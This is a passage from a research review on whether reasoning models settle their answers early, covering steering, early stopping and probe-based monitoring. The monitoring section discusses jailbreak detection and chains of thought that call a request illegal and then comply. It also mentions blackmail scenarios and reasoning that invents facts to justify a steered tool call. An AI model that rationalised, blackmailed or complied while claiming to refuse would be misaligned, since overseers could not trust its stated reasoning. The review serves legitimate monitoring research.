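Two language models judged how the reasoning had changed. They agreed on 58 induced calls by Qwen3-4B on When2Call. In 53 of these, the model relied on invented facts or intentions, and in the other five it acknowledged an obstacle and then dismissed it. Esakkiraja and colleagues conclude that the reasoning often rationalises a decision that steering has imposed. But an induced call often uses a tool that does not fit the request, and there are few honest arguments for doing that. The model invented much less when steering prevented a call, and in 18 of the 27 such cases the main change was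 longer and more hesitant reasoning.

Qwen3-4B was easier to steer with thinking on than with thinking off. At the highest strength on When2Call, steering induced a tool call in 62% of cases with thinking and 29% without. This suggests that steering influenced a decision that was still open more than it reversed a settled one. If the reasoning only justified an earlier decision, it should not have made that decision so much easier to change. However, steering acted on every generated token as well as on the prompt, so a longer chain also gave it more opportunities to influence the outcome.

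Steering tended to change decisions that the model reasoned about for longer when unsteered. For Qwen3-4B on When2Call, the unsteered reasoning averaged 420 tokens where steering induced a tool call and 158 where it failed to. The difference went the same way in all eight such comparisons, though in one it was tiny. The model probably reasoned longer when the decision was closer.

Steering could change the outcome even when the early prediction was confident. For a request to find a unisex salon in Pleasanton, the probe predicted a tool call with probability 0.9992. When steered, the model wrote nearly three times as much reasoning, including doubts about whether it needed the name of the state, and made no call.

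### Replacing states in a calculation

In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) used a more localised intervention called activation patching. They copied hidden states from one problem into the same part of another, rather than adding a vector everywhere, and checked whether the answer changed accordingly. The copied states come from an ordinary run of the model, so they avoid the extreme values that strong steering produces.

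The problems were short chains of sums (such as A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?). Before the reasoning began, the best linear probes on Qwen2.5-7B recovered the final answer 17% to 36% of the time, depending on the type of problem. During the reasoning, they reached 95% to 100%. Patching the states of the written reasoning, especially towards its end, changed the final answer, while patching the states of the question did not.

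In these calculations, the model clearly produces its answer during the reasoning. Kudo and colleagues patched the states after the reasoning was in place, so their result shows only that the model does not take its answer directly from the question at that point. An early state could still have influenced what the model wrote, a possibility they did not study.

### Removing the reasoning or making it misleading

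Cox and colleagues also altered the text. For each model and task, they replaced the reasoning in 50 correct responses with an ellipsis. Separately, they had GPT-5 make small edits to the reasoning so that it implied the opposite answer without stating it. The table gives the range across the five models.

| Task | Answers changed, reasoning removed | Answers changed, reasoning misleading |
|---|---|---|
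| Anachronisms | 2% to 14% | 52% to 78% |
| Social acceptability | 0% to 2% | 10% to 38% |
| Sports | 10% to 52% | 16% to 54% |
| Logical deduction | 0% to 20% | 18% to 40% |

Removing the reasoning changed at most a fifth of the answers in 18 of the 20 combinations, but this may understate how much the models needed it. On logical deduction, Qwen 2.5 3B kept all 50 answers. In the main experiment, though, its accuracy was 83.2% with reasoning and 72.4% without, so it must have got wrong without reasoning at least 13% of the questions it got right with it. The prompts differed, and the ellipsis version still contained four examples of worked reasoning, which may have helped the model.

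The anachronism results are the clearest evidence that early prediction does not show commitment. A probe could predict those answers almost perfectly before the reasoning began, and the models could usually produce them without it. Yet every model changed more than half of its answers when the reasoning supported the opposite answer. Cox and colleagues describe such answers as formed early but "held defeasibly", meaning that later reasoning can still overturn them.

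### When a false step reaches the answer

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu measured the influence of a single reasoning step. They took chains in which Gemma-2-9B had reached the right answer, falsified one step, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. They changed a number or an operation on GSM8K, while on MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard they inserted verbal errors, such as a confident claim that a wrong option is correct.

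| Questions | Accuracy without edits | Wrong answer after a false step |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 40.9% |

They conclude that the written steps influence the answer more when a task is harder for the model. Their best evidence comes from comparing subjects within MMLU, where the question format and types of edit stay the same. The error rate there ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts. Llama-3.1-8B also made far more errors on the two harder benchmarks. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was trained for long reasoning, had much lower error rates throughout, at most 16.8%.

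The rate for BIG-Bench Hard is probably too high, because the automatic scoring marked some correct answers as wrong. In a random sample, the rate was 44% by the original labels but 24% by human annotators' labels, which was still higher than the annotators' 15% for MMLU. After any disturbance, a model is also more likely to make an error on a hard question than on an easy one, so some of these errors may have little to do with the false step.

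The kind of error also matters, although Jia and Mu attribute only 0.8% of the variation that their statistical model explains to the type of edit and 98.8% to task difficulty. On the multistep arithmetic problems in BIG-Bench Hard, changing a number led to a wrong answer 64.5% of the time, compared with 18.6% for verbal errors. A false number enters the calculation directly, while the model can keep calculating after a false remark.

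On GSM8K, Gemma usually continued correctly without commenting on the error. Its final answer may not have been settled by then, since the models that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested got most GSM8K problems wrong when they had to answer immediately. Gemma probably recalculated the altered step from the numbers in the question and still needed the steps after it.

A false step a quarter of the way through led to a wrong answer 33.5% of the time, compared with 22.5% for one three-quarters of the way through. When Scalena and colleagues corrupted numbers, earlier errors also did more harm. Jia and Mu also found that probes could predict whether an error would reach the answer, but steering along a single probe direction did not change the outcome. Steering along eight directions changed the outcome in 14 of 57 cases in which the error had reached the answer.

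### Recovery is not commitment

An answer may survive an edit because the model recovers from it later in its reasoning. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested nine reasoning models on problems they could all solve. They inserted wrong steps, false facts, random characters or unrelated text at five points in each model's reasoning, then sampled eight continuations. The models usually recovered, though less often after early edits, and the smallest model recovered least.

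The text shows how the models recovered. After a false claim about multiplying by nine, one model wrote that this was "not quite right" and returned to the equation in the problem. After most edits, the models expressed doubt more often, and their reasoning usually grew longer.

Two further tests suggest that this doubt helps. When von Recum and colleagues paraphrased the reasoning, expressions of doubt fell from about 15% of sentences to under 8%, and accuracy dropped more consistently than after any other edit. In the second test, they inserted the start of an unrelated chain of thought a tenth of the way through the reasoning. Adding the word "Wait" after it raised the share of logic problems that the models mostly got right by about 20 percentage points. If one added word can make that much difference, the answers were not yet settled at that point.

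A small effect from an artificial edit is also weak evidence that the reasoning doesn't matter, because the model may ignore the edit. *Thought Branches* (2025) studied scenarios in which a model might blackmail someone or report wrongdoing. Sentences written by hand or taken from other models had little effect on what the model did. They often clashed with the surrounding text, and the model ignored or soon overrode them. Replacement sentences that the model generated itself at the same point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating the behaviour.

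### A wrong answer that reasoning rarely repairs

Thinking for longer does not always correct an initial mistake. In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away to wash a car. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Jo tested five sets of preliminary instructions, with thinking on and off. The model recommended walking in 194 of the 210 rollouts and driving in 10. In each condition, 85% to 100% of the sampled rollouts were wrong.

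The first version of the experiment seemed to show that thinking helped. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, 45% to 95% of recommendations were wrong with thinking on, depending on the instructions. Jo read the 35 rollouts without a recommendation and found that 31 had run out of tokens while the model was still thinking. After Jo raised the limit to 4,096, no rollout was cut off and the error rate returned to 85% to 100%. The lower limit had hidden wrong answers, unlike in Kirin's GSM8K experiment, where the token limit had made right answers look wrong.

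Jo uses "commitment" to mean the first recommendation in the text, so the high error rate alone doesn't show that the answer had stopped depending on the reasoning. To look for an earlier decision, Jo used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's hidden states. Just before the recommendation, the oracle's output was "walk" in 10 of 16 rollouts that recommended walking and in 5 of the 6 that recommended driving. On unrelated prompts, its output was "walk" only 17% of the time.

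Jo suggests that walking is the model's default and that longer reasoning occasionally overrides it. Nine of the ten correct recommendations did come with thinking on. But the oracle's reading came immediately before the model recommended driving, when any override should already have happened. The oracle may have detected the option that the question makes more tempting instead of the model's decision. Its readings also depend on how its prompt is worded. On hidden states that included the recommendation to walk itself, the oracle was right in 11 of 16 cases when asked to choose between walking and driving, but in only two when asked what answer the model would give.

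### Leaning or commitment

Most of these results fit a strong initial leaning better than commitment. A leaning makes one answer likely as long as the reasoning takes its usual course, so a probe can detect it early, the model can often give the answer without reasoning, and steering can strengthen or reverse the leaning. All of this can happen even if the model would change its answer when the reasoning supports a different one, as it usually did on anachronism questions.

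The social acceptability task is the most likely case of early commitment. Reasoning barely helped there, removing it changed at most 2% of the answers, and 62% to 90% of the answers stayed the same when the reasoning was misleading. But a slightly altered argument about good manners may be less persuasive than a false date, and the model may have rejected the argument while writing its conclusion instead of committing to an answer earlier.

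A better test would steer the model's state only at the last token of the question, at a strength close to the natural difference between "yes" and "no" states, and then let the model reason without further steering. If the answer changed, the experimenter could replace the reasoning with passages that the same model had written in support of the original answer. If the model still gave the steered answer, that would be good evidence of commitment. If it returned to the original answer, the steering had created only a tendency that different reasoning could override.

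## Early stopping

Someone running a reasoning model can let a chain of thought finish, or cut it off and take the answer the model would give at that point. Stopping improves accuracy if the current answer is more likely to be right than the final one. Zhou and colleagues call these two probabilities "commitment" and "verdict" in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*. A predictor of success like David's estimates only the second, the chance that the final answer will be right.

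### Why predicting success does not tell you when to stop

Suppose an exact forecast gives a chain a 50% chance of ending correctly. The next paragraph of reasoning may raise the forecast to 70% or lower it to 30%, but the average of the possible new values must still be 50%. If the average were 60%, anyone who knew that would already put the chance of success at 60%. A quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value is called a martingale. If Φₜ is the forecast after step t and Fₜ is everything the model has generated so far, then

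E[Φₜ₊₁ | Fₜ] = Φₜ.

This holds whether further reasoning helps or hurts, because an exact forecast already accounts for everything the model might do next, including abandoning a correct answer.

The chance that the current answer is right, πₜ, has no such constraint. It usually rises as the model works through a problem, and it falls if the model abandons a right answer for a wrong one. Zhou and colleagues give an example of two chains with the same 50% forecast of success. The current answer is right 75% of the time in chain A and 25% in chain B, so stopping now instead of continuing raises accuracy by 25 percentage points on A and lowers it by 25 on B. This could happen if A went on to lose a third of its right answers and correct none of its wrong ones, while B corrected a third of its wrong answers and lost none of its right ones. An exact forecast of success would be 50% for both chains,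 so it couldn't be used to decide which one to stop.

Wang and Zhu compared forced answers with free continuations in real chains and found that, early on, the probability of a correct answer can differ greatly between the two. Stopping at that point because the chain looked likely to succeed would have lost many correct answers.

An exact forecast has the martingale property, meaning its changes cannot be predicted in advance, but a trained probe only approximates such a forecast. Zhou and colleagues trained probes to predict final correctness and got AUROCs of about 0.75 and 0.74 for two models. Roughly a quarter of the variance in the step-to-step changes of these probes' scores was predictable. A steady fall in a probe's score may therefore reflect a flaw in the probe rather than harmful reasoning.

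Cost changes the decision. If each token costs λ, in units of accuracy, and the model is expected to write K more tokens, continuing is worthwhile only if

Φₜ − πₜ > λK.

A stopping rule can be useful even if it makes answers slightly less accurate. For example, suppose the current answer is 90% likely to be right and 2,000 more tokens would raise that to 92%. Stopping is sensible for anyone who would rather save those tokens than gain two percentage points of accuracy.

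### How often continuing loses a right answer

Zhou and colleagues measured how often a model that has reached a right answer ends with a wrong one if it continues reasoning. They had R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B solve MATH problems with a limit of 4,096 tokens and forced an answer every 512 tokens. In 379 chains, at least one forced answer in the first 2,048 tokens was right. They sampled four new continuations from the first such checkpoint in each of these chains, whether or not the original chain had ended correctly. On average, 3.6% of the continuations ended with a wrong answer (95% confidence interval 2.2% to 5.2%).

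That 3.6% covers only chains whose current answer was right, where continuing could not improve the answer. It therefore doesn't measure the gain available from stopping early. A real stopping rule has to be applied without knowing which answers are right, so it would also stop chains that were about to correct a wrong one.

The losses came mostly from a few problems. In 348 of the 379 cases, all four continuations kept the right answer. In 12 cases the original chain had gone on to a wrong answer, and new continuations from those points kept the right one only 47.9% of the time, compared with 98.0% in the other cases. When the researchers sampled eight new chains for each of 367 problems, ten problems produced 40% of the chains that were right early and wrong at the end. Whether a chain loses a right answer therefore depends partly on the question, as does whether it succeeds.

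In another test, they inserted a false correction into the reasoning at 90 of the points where the model had the right answer. The correction began "Wait, I made an error earlier" and gave a wrong answer. When the model had to answer immediately, it was right only 32.2% of the time and usually repeated the inserted answer. When it could continue reasoning, it was right 93.6% of the time, almost the same as the 94.4% without the false correction.

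Stopping right after the false correction would have been a serious mistake, and a forecast of final success could not have been used to detect it, because the forecast barely changed. This also matters for studies that track forced answers, since a sudden change in the forced answer can look lasting even when the model is about to return to its earlier answer.

### The most that stopping could gain

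Zhou and colleagues also replayed stopping rules on chains they had not used for training, 110 from the 1.5B model and 80 from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The perfect rule in the table uses the right answer to stop each chain at its best checkpoint. Their own rule, the drift alarm, stops a chain when a trained predictor indicates that the current answer has been getting worse. Answer agreement stops when two forced answers in a row match, and the checkpoint vote takes the most common of eight forced answers.

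| Rule | 1.5B accuracy | 1.5B tokens | 7B accuracy | 7B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full chain | 77.3% | 2,808 | 77.5% | 3,015 |
| Perfect rule | 79.1% | 1,713 | 80.0% | 1,836 |
| Drift alarm | 74.5% | 2,624 | 73.8% | 2,767 |
| Answer agreement | 65.5% | 1,625 | 61.3% | 1,535 |
| Checkpoint vote | 71.8% | 3,087 | 65.0% | 3,315 |

Even the perfect rule gained only 1.8 points for the smaller model and 2.5 for the larger. Each gain amounts to two chains, so both estimates are rough, and their confidence intervals start at zero. More frequent checkpoints might increase the perfect rule's gain slightly by catching right answers that appeared only briefly. In a separate set of 240 chains, checking every 256 tokens instead of every 512 increased the number found to be right early but wrong at the end from five to seven.

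The perfect rule's larger benefit was using 39% fewer tokens. But among the rules that didn't need the right answer, none of the 44 versions tested on the 1.5B model or the 21 tested on the 7B model improved accuracy while using fewer tokens. On the 1.5B model, the versions that saved tokens lost between 0.9 and 45.5 points of accuracy. The drift alarm did no better than cutting every chain at a fixed length that used the same number of tokens.

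This test put some of the rules at a disadvantage. The 512-token spacing is about ten times the length of a reasoning step, and two published rules that check every step never triggered at their recommended settings. Zhou and colleagues had not saved the token probabilities, so they could not test rules that stop when the model is confident.

### Why longer reasoning can look harmful

Other evidence for stopping early comes from curves that show accuracy falling as reasoning gets longer. These curves often include only the chains still running at each length, so the sample changes along the curve. Suppose four chains are running and three would give the right answer if stopped. If two of those three finish, accuracy among the remaining chains falls from 75% to 50%, although no answer has changed.

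To separate the two effects, Zhou and colleagues take the chains still running at the later length and compare their accuracy at both lengths. The difference is the effect of changed answers. The rest of the change in the curve comes from the chains that finished in between, which account for the entire 25-point drop in the example.

They applied this to six reasoning models. The table gives some of the results in percentage points. Every row except the last covers 2,048 to 4,096 tokens.

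| Model | Change in the curve | From changed answers | From the changed sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −8.3 | +8.5 | −16.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | −4.4 | +20.0 | −24.4 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | −9.3 | +16.6 | −25.9 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | +7.1 | +8.7 | −1.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, 4,096 to 16,384 tokens | −28.6 | +7.9 | −36.5 |

Wherever a curve fell, it fell because the sample changed, while the chains still running became more accurate on average. This is less certain for the last row, where the interval for changed answers runs from −4.4 to +21.8. The sample changes because easy problems tend to finish early and correctly, which leaves the hard ones. David's probe lost accuracy at long prefixes for a similar reason.

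A check that did not force answers mid-chain supports the same conclusion. When the researchers grouped chains by length, accuracy fell by about 9 points for every extra 512 tokens in both R1-Distill-Qwen models. Among chains that ended on their own, it fell by only 2.4 points for the 1.5B model and 1.1 for the 7B model. Most of the apparent decline came from chains that had reached the token limit.

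### Savings from stopping a settled answer

Several studies report large token savings from probes that detect when an answer has settled. The abstract of *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana et al.) reports savings of up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy. In the paper's detailed results for DeepSeek-R1, however, stopping at 95% probe confidence saved 68% of tokens on MMLU, and stopping at 80% confidence saved 50% on GPQA-Diamond. Both thresholds kept 97% of the model's original accuracy.

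In this experiment, the probe decides when to stop and also supplies the answer, so the method works only with a fixed set of options. Boppana and colleagues report no comparison with a simpler rule. This omission matters most on MMLU, where Qwen3-32B kept 86% of its accuracy without any reasoning in Xu and colleagues' tests.

Scalena and colleagues stopped a chain once their probe had classified several sentences in a row as having reached the final answer. They report savings of up to 55% in the abstract but up to 35% in the conclusion. The higher figure is a median for the most favourable cases, which include Gemma 4 on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark. In that case, the probe triggered too early on 16% of chains and never triggered on 25% of those it should have stopped.

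For GPT-OSS-20B on MATH-500, stopping after a single such sentence saved 39% of tokens and kept 89% of the full accuracy. Requiring five in a row saved 26% of tokens and kept 98% of the accuracy. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, the same probe saved only 6% of tokens, and accuracy fell from 97% to 86%.

The probe did better than cutting every chain at a fixed percentage of its length. No one could use that baseline in practice, since the final length is unknown while the model is writing, but the comparison shows that the probe had learned more than the average stopping point. The sample left out chains where the model was right without reasoning, which are the safest to cut short, so savings on ordinary questions could be larger.

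Datta and colleagues' probe estimates whether an answer forced at the current point would match the final one. Using it to stop Qwen3-4B early saved 500 tokens per question and lowered accuracy by less than 2%. On numeric problems, saving 1,000 tokens lowered accuracy by about 4%. Judging from their other figures, the chains averaged roughly 1,500 to 2,300 tokens, so 500 tokens is between a fifth and a third of a chain. A single probe trained on all the tasks did about as well as a separate probe for each.

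Their only baseline draws a random number after every sentence and ends the chain if the number is high enough, so it often stops before the model has done much reasoning. A fixed token limit would have been a harder baseline to beat.

### Detecting the first appearance of the answer

The most direct way to save tokens is to stop as soon as the model has worked out the answer it will eventually give. *TERMINATOR* (Nagle, Saydaliev and colleagues, 2026) trains a classifier to recognise this point. Another language model marked where each of about 111,000 completed chains first derived its final answer, and the classifier learned to predict from the reasoning model's hidden states whether that point had passed. The classifier consists of a single layer like those in the reasoning model, with a small output layer on top. During generation it makes a prediction at every token, and it ends the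 reasoning when most of the last ten predictions are positive.

The results for Qwen3-8B vary widely by task:

| Benchmark | Reasoning tokens saved | Accuracy with early stopping |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 55% | 91% |
| AIME 2025 | 29% | 69% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 30% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 14% | 56% |

On all four benchmarks, Nagle and colleagues found that the classifier came close to the accuracy and length they would have got by cutting each chain where its final answer first appeared. Accuracy was flat beyond that point, but this flatness is nearly guaranteed because they located the point only after seeing the model's final answer. When a model derives 12 and then rechecks it, the cutoff is the first derivation of 12 if the recheck confirms it, or the first derivation of 15 if the model changes its answer to 15. The classifier has to predict whether the recheck will confirm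 12 when the model first derives it.

It usually managed this on MATH-500. It tended to stop too early only when the answer first appeared in the last 30% of the chain, and the answer came that late in just 7% of chains. On AIME 2025, it tended to stop too early when the answer appeared in the last 20% of the chain, as happened with 34% of chains.

The classifier compares well with some other stopping methods. Thought Calibration, which uses linear probes, saved only 6% of tokens on MATH-500 at 90% accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond it saved 21%, more than TERMINATOR, but its accuracy was lower, at 53%. Dynasor, which stops after eight forced answers in a row agree, saved many tokens but lost a lot of accuracy, as answer agreement did in Zhou and colleagues' replay.

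On a set of MATH-500 problems, the classifier reduced Qwen3-8B's average response time from 32.7 to 14.1 seconds, even though running it slowed generation by 10.8%. The benefit would be smaller on GPQA-Diamond, where the classifier saves few tokens. Producing and labelling the training chains took about 1,400 GPU-hours. The classifier also transfers unevenly between subjects. When Nagle and colleagues trained it only on programming problems, it saved 4% of tokens on GPQA-Diamond.

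Inserting the marker that ends the reasoning doesn't always make a model answer. Zhou and colleagues inserted it at 160 points without adding an answer cue. In 69% of cases, the model gave no final answer in the next 220 tokens and tended to resume reasoning instead. Counting only reasoning tokens can therefore overstate the savings from stopping early, while response time includes whatever the model writes after the marker.

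### Why the results seem to conflict

Most of the disagreement is about what counts as success. Zhou and colleagues looked for rules that improve accuracy while using fewer tokens, and found none. The other studies accept some loss of accuracy in exchange for using fewer tokens. Their token savings are consistent with Zhou and colleagues' replay, in which a perfect rule cut tokens by 39%.

The losses are also more similar than the headline results suggest. Scalena and colleagues' probe lost about 9 percentage points on MATH-500 while saving 39% of tokens. Stopping on answer agreement lost 11.8 points on R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B while saving 42%. The models and samples differ, so the comparison is only approximate, but neither loss is negligible.

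Practical differences explain some of the rest. The probes could stop a chain at any sentence or token, whereas Zhou and colleagues' rules could stop one only at 512-token checkpoints. Their 4,096-token limit also cut off about 40% of the 1.5B model's chains, many of them probably before the model had reached an answer. Nagle and colleagues allowed at least 32,768 tokens, which leaves room for long stretches of rechecking that a good rule can remove.

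A fair comparison would run all the stopping rules on the same chains and plot accuracy against total tokens, including the tokens for any forced answers. It should also include a fixed token limit and an immediate answer without reasoning as baselines.

### Using early predictions to set budgets

The rules above monitor a chain and stop it when the answer seems settled. On most problems that need calculation, a prediction from the first few tokens comes too early to justify stopping. It could still help decide how much computation to spend on a question, even if the predictor is only detecting difficulty. Lugoloobi and colleagues' probe made its prediction from the question alone, before the first token of the chain.

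The case for a small reasoning budget is clearest for tool selection, where the model's choice almost never changed as it reasoned. Datta and colleagues did not plot accuracy against tokens saved for this task, because the stopping point made almost no difference. A developer could turn off reasoning for tool selection without a probe, but turning it off for the study's numeric problems would lose most of the accuracy.

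But a developer cannot tell from a low chance of success whether to allow more tokens or fewer. In Bulut's experiment, a higher token limit let Ministral-3 3B solve most of the problems it had been failing, but made almost no difference to Gemma-4 E4B. A rule for allocating tokens has to predict how much a higher limit would improve the answer, which a forecast of success at one fixed limit does not measure.

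The same difficulty arises with very hard problems. Zhou and colleagues ran R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B four times on each of 30 problems from AIME 2024, and 88% of the chains reached the 4,096-token limit. Among those chains, the share whose forced answer was correct rose from 0.9% to 10.4% as the reasoning grew longer. Stopping early on these problems would have saved most of the tokens and lost few correct answers. A larger budget might have produced more correct answers, but each would have taken many tokens.

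Reasoning models already adjust the length of their chains to the problem to some extent. Of the 367 chains the 1.5B model wrote for harder MATH problems, 97 had ended by 2,048 tokens and 151 were still running at 4,096. A predicted token budget is useful only if it improves on the model's own stopping point. The proper test would compare budgets set by an early prediction with a single limit for all questions, using the same total number of tokens for both.

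Developers can also shorten the reasoning by changing its first word, which doesn't require predicting whether the reasoning will succeed. Liu and colleagues did this with little loss of accuracy.

### Dropping weak attempts

An early prediction could also save tokens when a model attempts the same question several times. In Zhou and colleagues' replay, the only accuracy gains that held up statistically came from rules that combine several attempts, which used three to five times as many tokens as a single chain. Dropping the weakest attempts after a few dozen tokens would avoid much of that extra token use, provided the right attempts remained.

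A probe that detects only a question's difficulty doesn't help with early stopping, because using it to choose among attempts at the same question would be no better than choosing at random. Applying one cutoff to all questions would drop every attempt at the hard ones.

A simple calculation shows how good the predictor must be. Suppose each of two independent attempts has a 50% chance of being right. Both are right a quarter of the time, and exactly one is right half of the time. If the predictor ranks a right attempt above a wrong one with probability q, keeping the higher-ranked attempt gives a success rate of

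0.25 + 0.5q.

Kirin's probe ranked 74% of pairs correctly after 48 tokens on logic puzzles. With q = 0.74, the success rate would rise from 50% to 62%, with only 48 extra tokens generated. On GSM8K the probe ranked just 53% of pairs correctly, which would raise the success rate to 51.5%. Bulut's four-token probe was at chance within questions on MATH, so it would not have raised the success rate. The figure for logic puzzles may be too high, because Kirin excluded attempts that gave no usable answer.

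Waiting longer doesn't guarantee a better choice. Even when choosing among complete chains, Yuan and colleagues' probe beat random choice for one model but not for another. The token-level certainty measured in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* becomes useful mainly near the end of an attempt, when most of the tokens have been generated. Dropping an attempt that late also discards the work that gave long chains their advantage over fresh starts in Bulut's experiment.

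## Monitoring

A developer monitors a model to find out whether it is behaving as intended and to step in when it is not. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses "monitorability" to mean how well people can tell whether a system is behaving as intended from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Early prediction could help with monitoring, because a probe might give warning of a bad output before the model writes it. But if an output can be predicted that early, the chain of thought may have had little to do with it, and a monitor that reads the chain of thought may miss the output's real cause.

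### Warnings from the prompt alone

In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) trained linear probes on the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. The probes predicted a property of the whole output, such as whether Llama-3.1-8B would refuse a request or break a required format. The system acts on a probe's prediction only when the probe's confidence is high enough. Otherwise, the model generates its output as usual.

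To set the level of confidence, Ashok and May draw on conformal prediction, a method for turning a classifier's scores into predictions with a known error rate. For an error rate of 10%, the standard version works like this:

1. Train a probe that assigns a probability to each possible behaviour.
2. Run it on 99 new prompts for which the model's behaviour is known. Score each prompt as 1 minus the probability the probe gave to what the model actually did, so that a high score means a bad prediction.
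3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.6.
4. For the next prompt, keep every behaviour whose score is at most 0.6, which means a probability of at least 0.4.

If the probe gives "refuse" 0.7 and "comply" 0.3, only "refuse" remains. If it gives them 0.55 and 0.45, both remain and there is no usable prediction. The method works because the next prompt's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places among the scores, so it has a 90% chance of falling within the first 90. This requires the new prompt to be exchangeable with the earlier ones, meaning that their order of arrival carries no information. Prompts from a new kind of user, or from an attacker who adapts to the probe, break that condition.

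The guarantee also limits errors only across all prompts together, so the usable predictions can be wrong more often. Suppose it permits 100 errors in 1,000 prompts, and 400 of the predictions keep both behaviours as possibilities, so they can't be wrong. All 100 errors could then fall among the other 600 predictions, which would be right only 83% of the time.

Ashok and May used the lowest confidence threshold above which at least 90% of the probe's predictions on held-out prompts were right. Because they chose the threshold using those same prompts, accuracy on new ones can be lower.

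| Behaviour | Prompts | Share with a confident prediction | Accuracy of those predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declining to answer | KnownUnknown | over 15% | over 90% |
| Declining to answer | SelfAware | over 44% | over 90% |
| Refusing a request | WildJailbreak | over 83% | over 90% |
| Breaking a JSON format | Three question sets | over 8% on two sets, none on the third | at least 84% |

The probes could also predict when the model would give a low-confidence answer, but were confident on only about 4% of prompts. On 27 text-classification datasets, they predicted the answers that the model would reach by a chain of thought. Skipping the reasoning when the probes were confident cut computation by 65% on average and lowered accuracy by at most 1.4 points. The probes were close to chance at predicting wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. Kazei found a similar contrast between refusals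 and errors, and Ashok and May's explanation, that a probe can't find knowledge the model lacks, is similar to Kazei's.

Much of the refusal outcome can be predicted from the prompts alone, so the refusal results are weaker than they look. WildJailbreak mixes malicious requests with harmless ones, and Ashok and May instructed the model to refuse the malicious ones. If the model usually obeys, a probe that recognises malicious requests will predict refusals well. KnownUnknown and SelfAware similarly mix questions that have answers with questions that don't. The results need a question-only baseline, for the same reason that correctness probes do.

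Liu, He and colleagues, in *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*, detected harmful prompting from hidden states before generation with up to 99% accuracy, even in models that went on to comply. Such a probe is useful for blocking requests, but it doesn't predict whether the model will refuse or help, because it would give the same warning in either case.

The abstract of the later conference version of *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* reports that an early-warning system built on the probes cut jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety training) by 91%. A developer judging that figure would need to know how many ordinary requests the system blocks, because blocking every request would prevent all jailbreaking.

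### Warnings during the reasoning

Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, studied five open reasoning models that had lost some of their safety training when developers fine-tuned them for reasoning. Given a harmful request, each model wrote a chain of thought and then either refused or gave a harmful response. A linear probe used the hidden state at the end of the last sentence of reasoning to predict which it would do. Because every request was harmful, the probe could not predict well just by recognising harm.

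They compared the probe with monitors that read the text, including fine-tuned classifiers and language models from OpenAI. The main measure is F1, which combines precision P (the share of predicted refusals that are real) with recall R (the share of real refusals that the monitor finds):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

The table shows results on StrongReject, a set of 313 harmful requests, when the monitors saw the full chain of thought, which was up to 500 tokens long. PR-AUC summarises precision and recall across all cut-offs, while F1 does so at a single cut-off. Both range from 0 to 100.

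| Model | F1, probe | F1, best text monitor | PR-AUC, probe | PR-AUC, best text monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B | 69.1 | 52.1 | 73.3 | 58.7 |
| s1.1-14B | 54.8 | 46.8 | 58.6 | 58.4 |
| s1.1-32B | 75.1 | 66.6 | 83.1 | 76.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 56.3 | 44.0 | 52.7 | 53.2 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 58.0 | 52.4 | 54.2 | 61.1 |

The probe has the best F1 for every model, and Chan and colleagues conclude that hidden states are a more reliable guide than the text. By PR-AUC, however, it clearly leads for only two of the five models, and it is well behind for R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Some of its lead in F1 may therefore come from a better cut-off. Most of the strongest text monitors were classifiers built to detect harmful content, and Chan and colleagues did not adjust them to predict refusals.

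Seven graduate students who judged 60 chains of thought also did worse than the probe, and those who had studied 100 labelled examples did worse than those who had not. The students said afterwards that they had relied on cues such as length. The text can also mislead. In one example, s1.1 writes that a request is illegal and that it should not respond, then gives the instructions anyway.

The probe predicts better as it reads more of the reasoning, which limits how early it can give a warning. For s1.1-7B, its F1 was about 50 before any reasoning and rose steadily to between 75 and 80 at the end. Guessing scores about 27, so roughly half of the improvement over guessing came from the request, presumably because some harmful requests are more likely to be refused than others, just as some mathematics problems are easier. The rest came from the reasoning, which suggests that the probe also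 detects the model's course of action. Chan and colleagues estimate that a reliable prediction requires about half of the chain.

They also found that a probe trained on complete chains could predict the final outcome from partial ones, and did so better than probes trained for that purpose. They suggest that the model's stance may be largely settled early. But a probe that had learned which requests tend to be refused would also transfer from complete chains to partial ones. Testing whether the probe can predict how outcomes differ across many attempts at the same request could separate the two explanations.

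### Why most alarms can be false

Bad outputs are usually rare, so even a good detector may give mostly false alarms. Suppose that 1% of outputs are bad and that a detector catches 80% of them, while also flagging 10% of the good ones. Among 10,000 outputs:

- 100 are bad, and the detector flags 80 of them.
- 9,900 are good, and the detector flags 990 of them.

Only 80 of the 1,070 alarms, about 7%, are right. If one output in 10,000 were bad, fewer than one alarm in a thousand would be right. The AUROC is 0.85 in both cases because it does not depend on how common bad outputs are. David's four-token probe had almost the same AUROC, which is therefore little guide to how useful its alarms would be.

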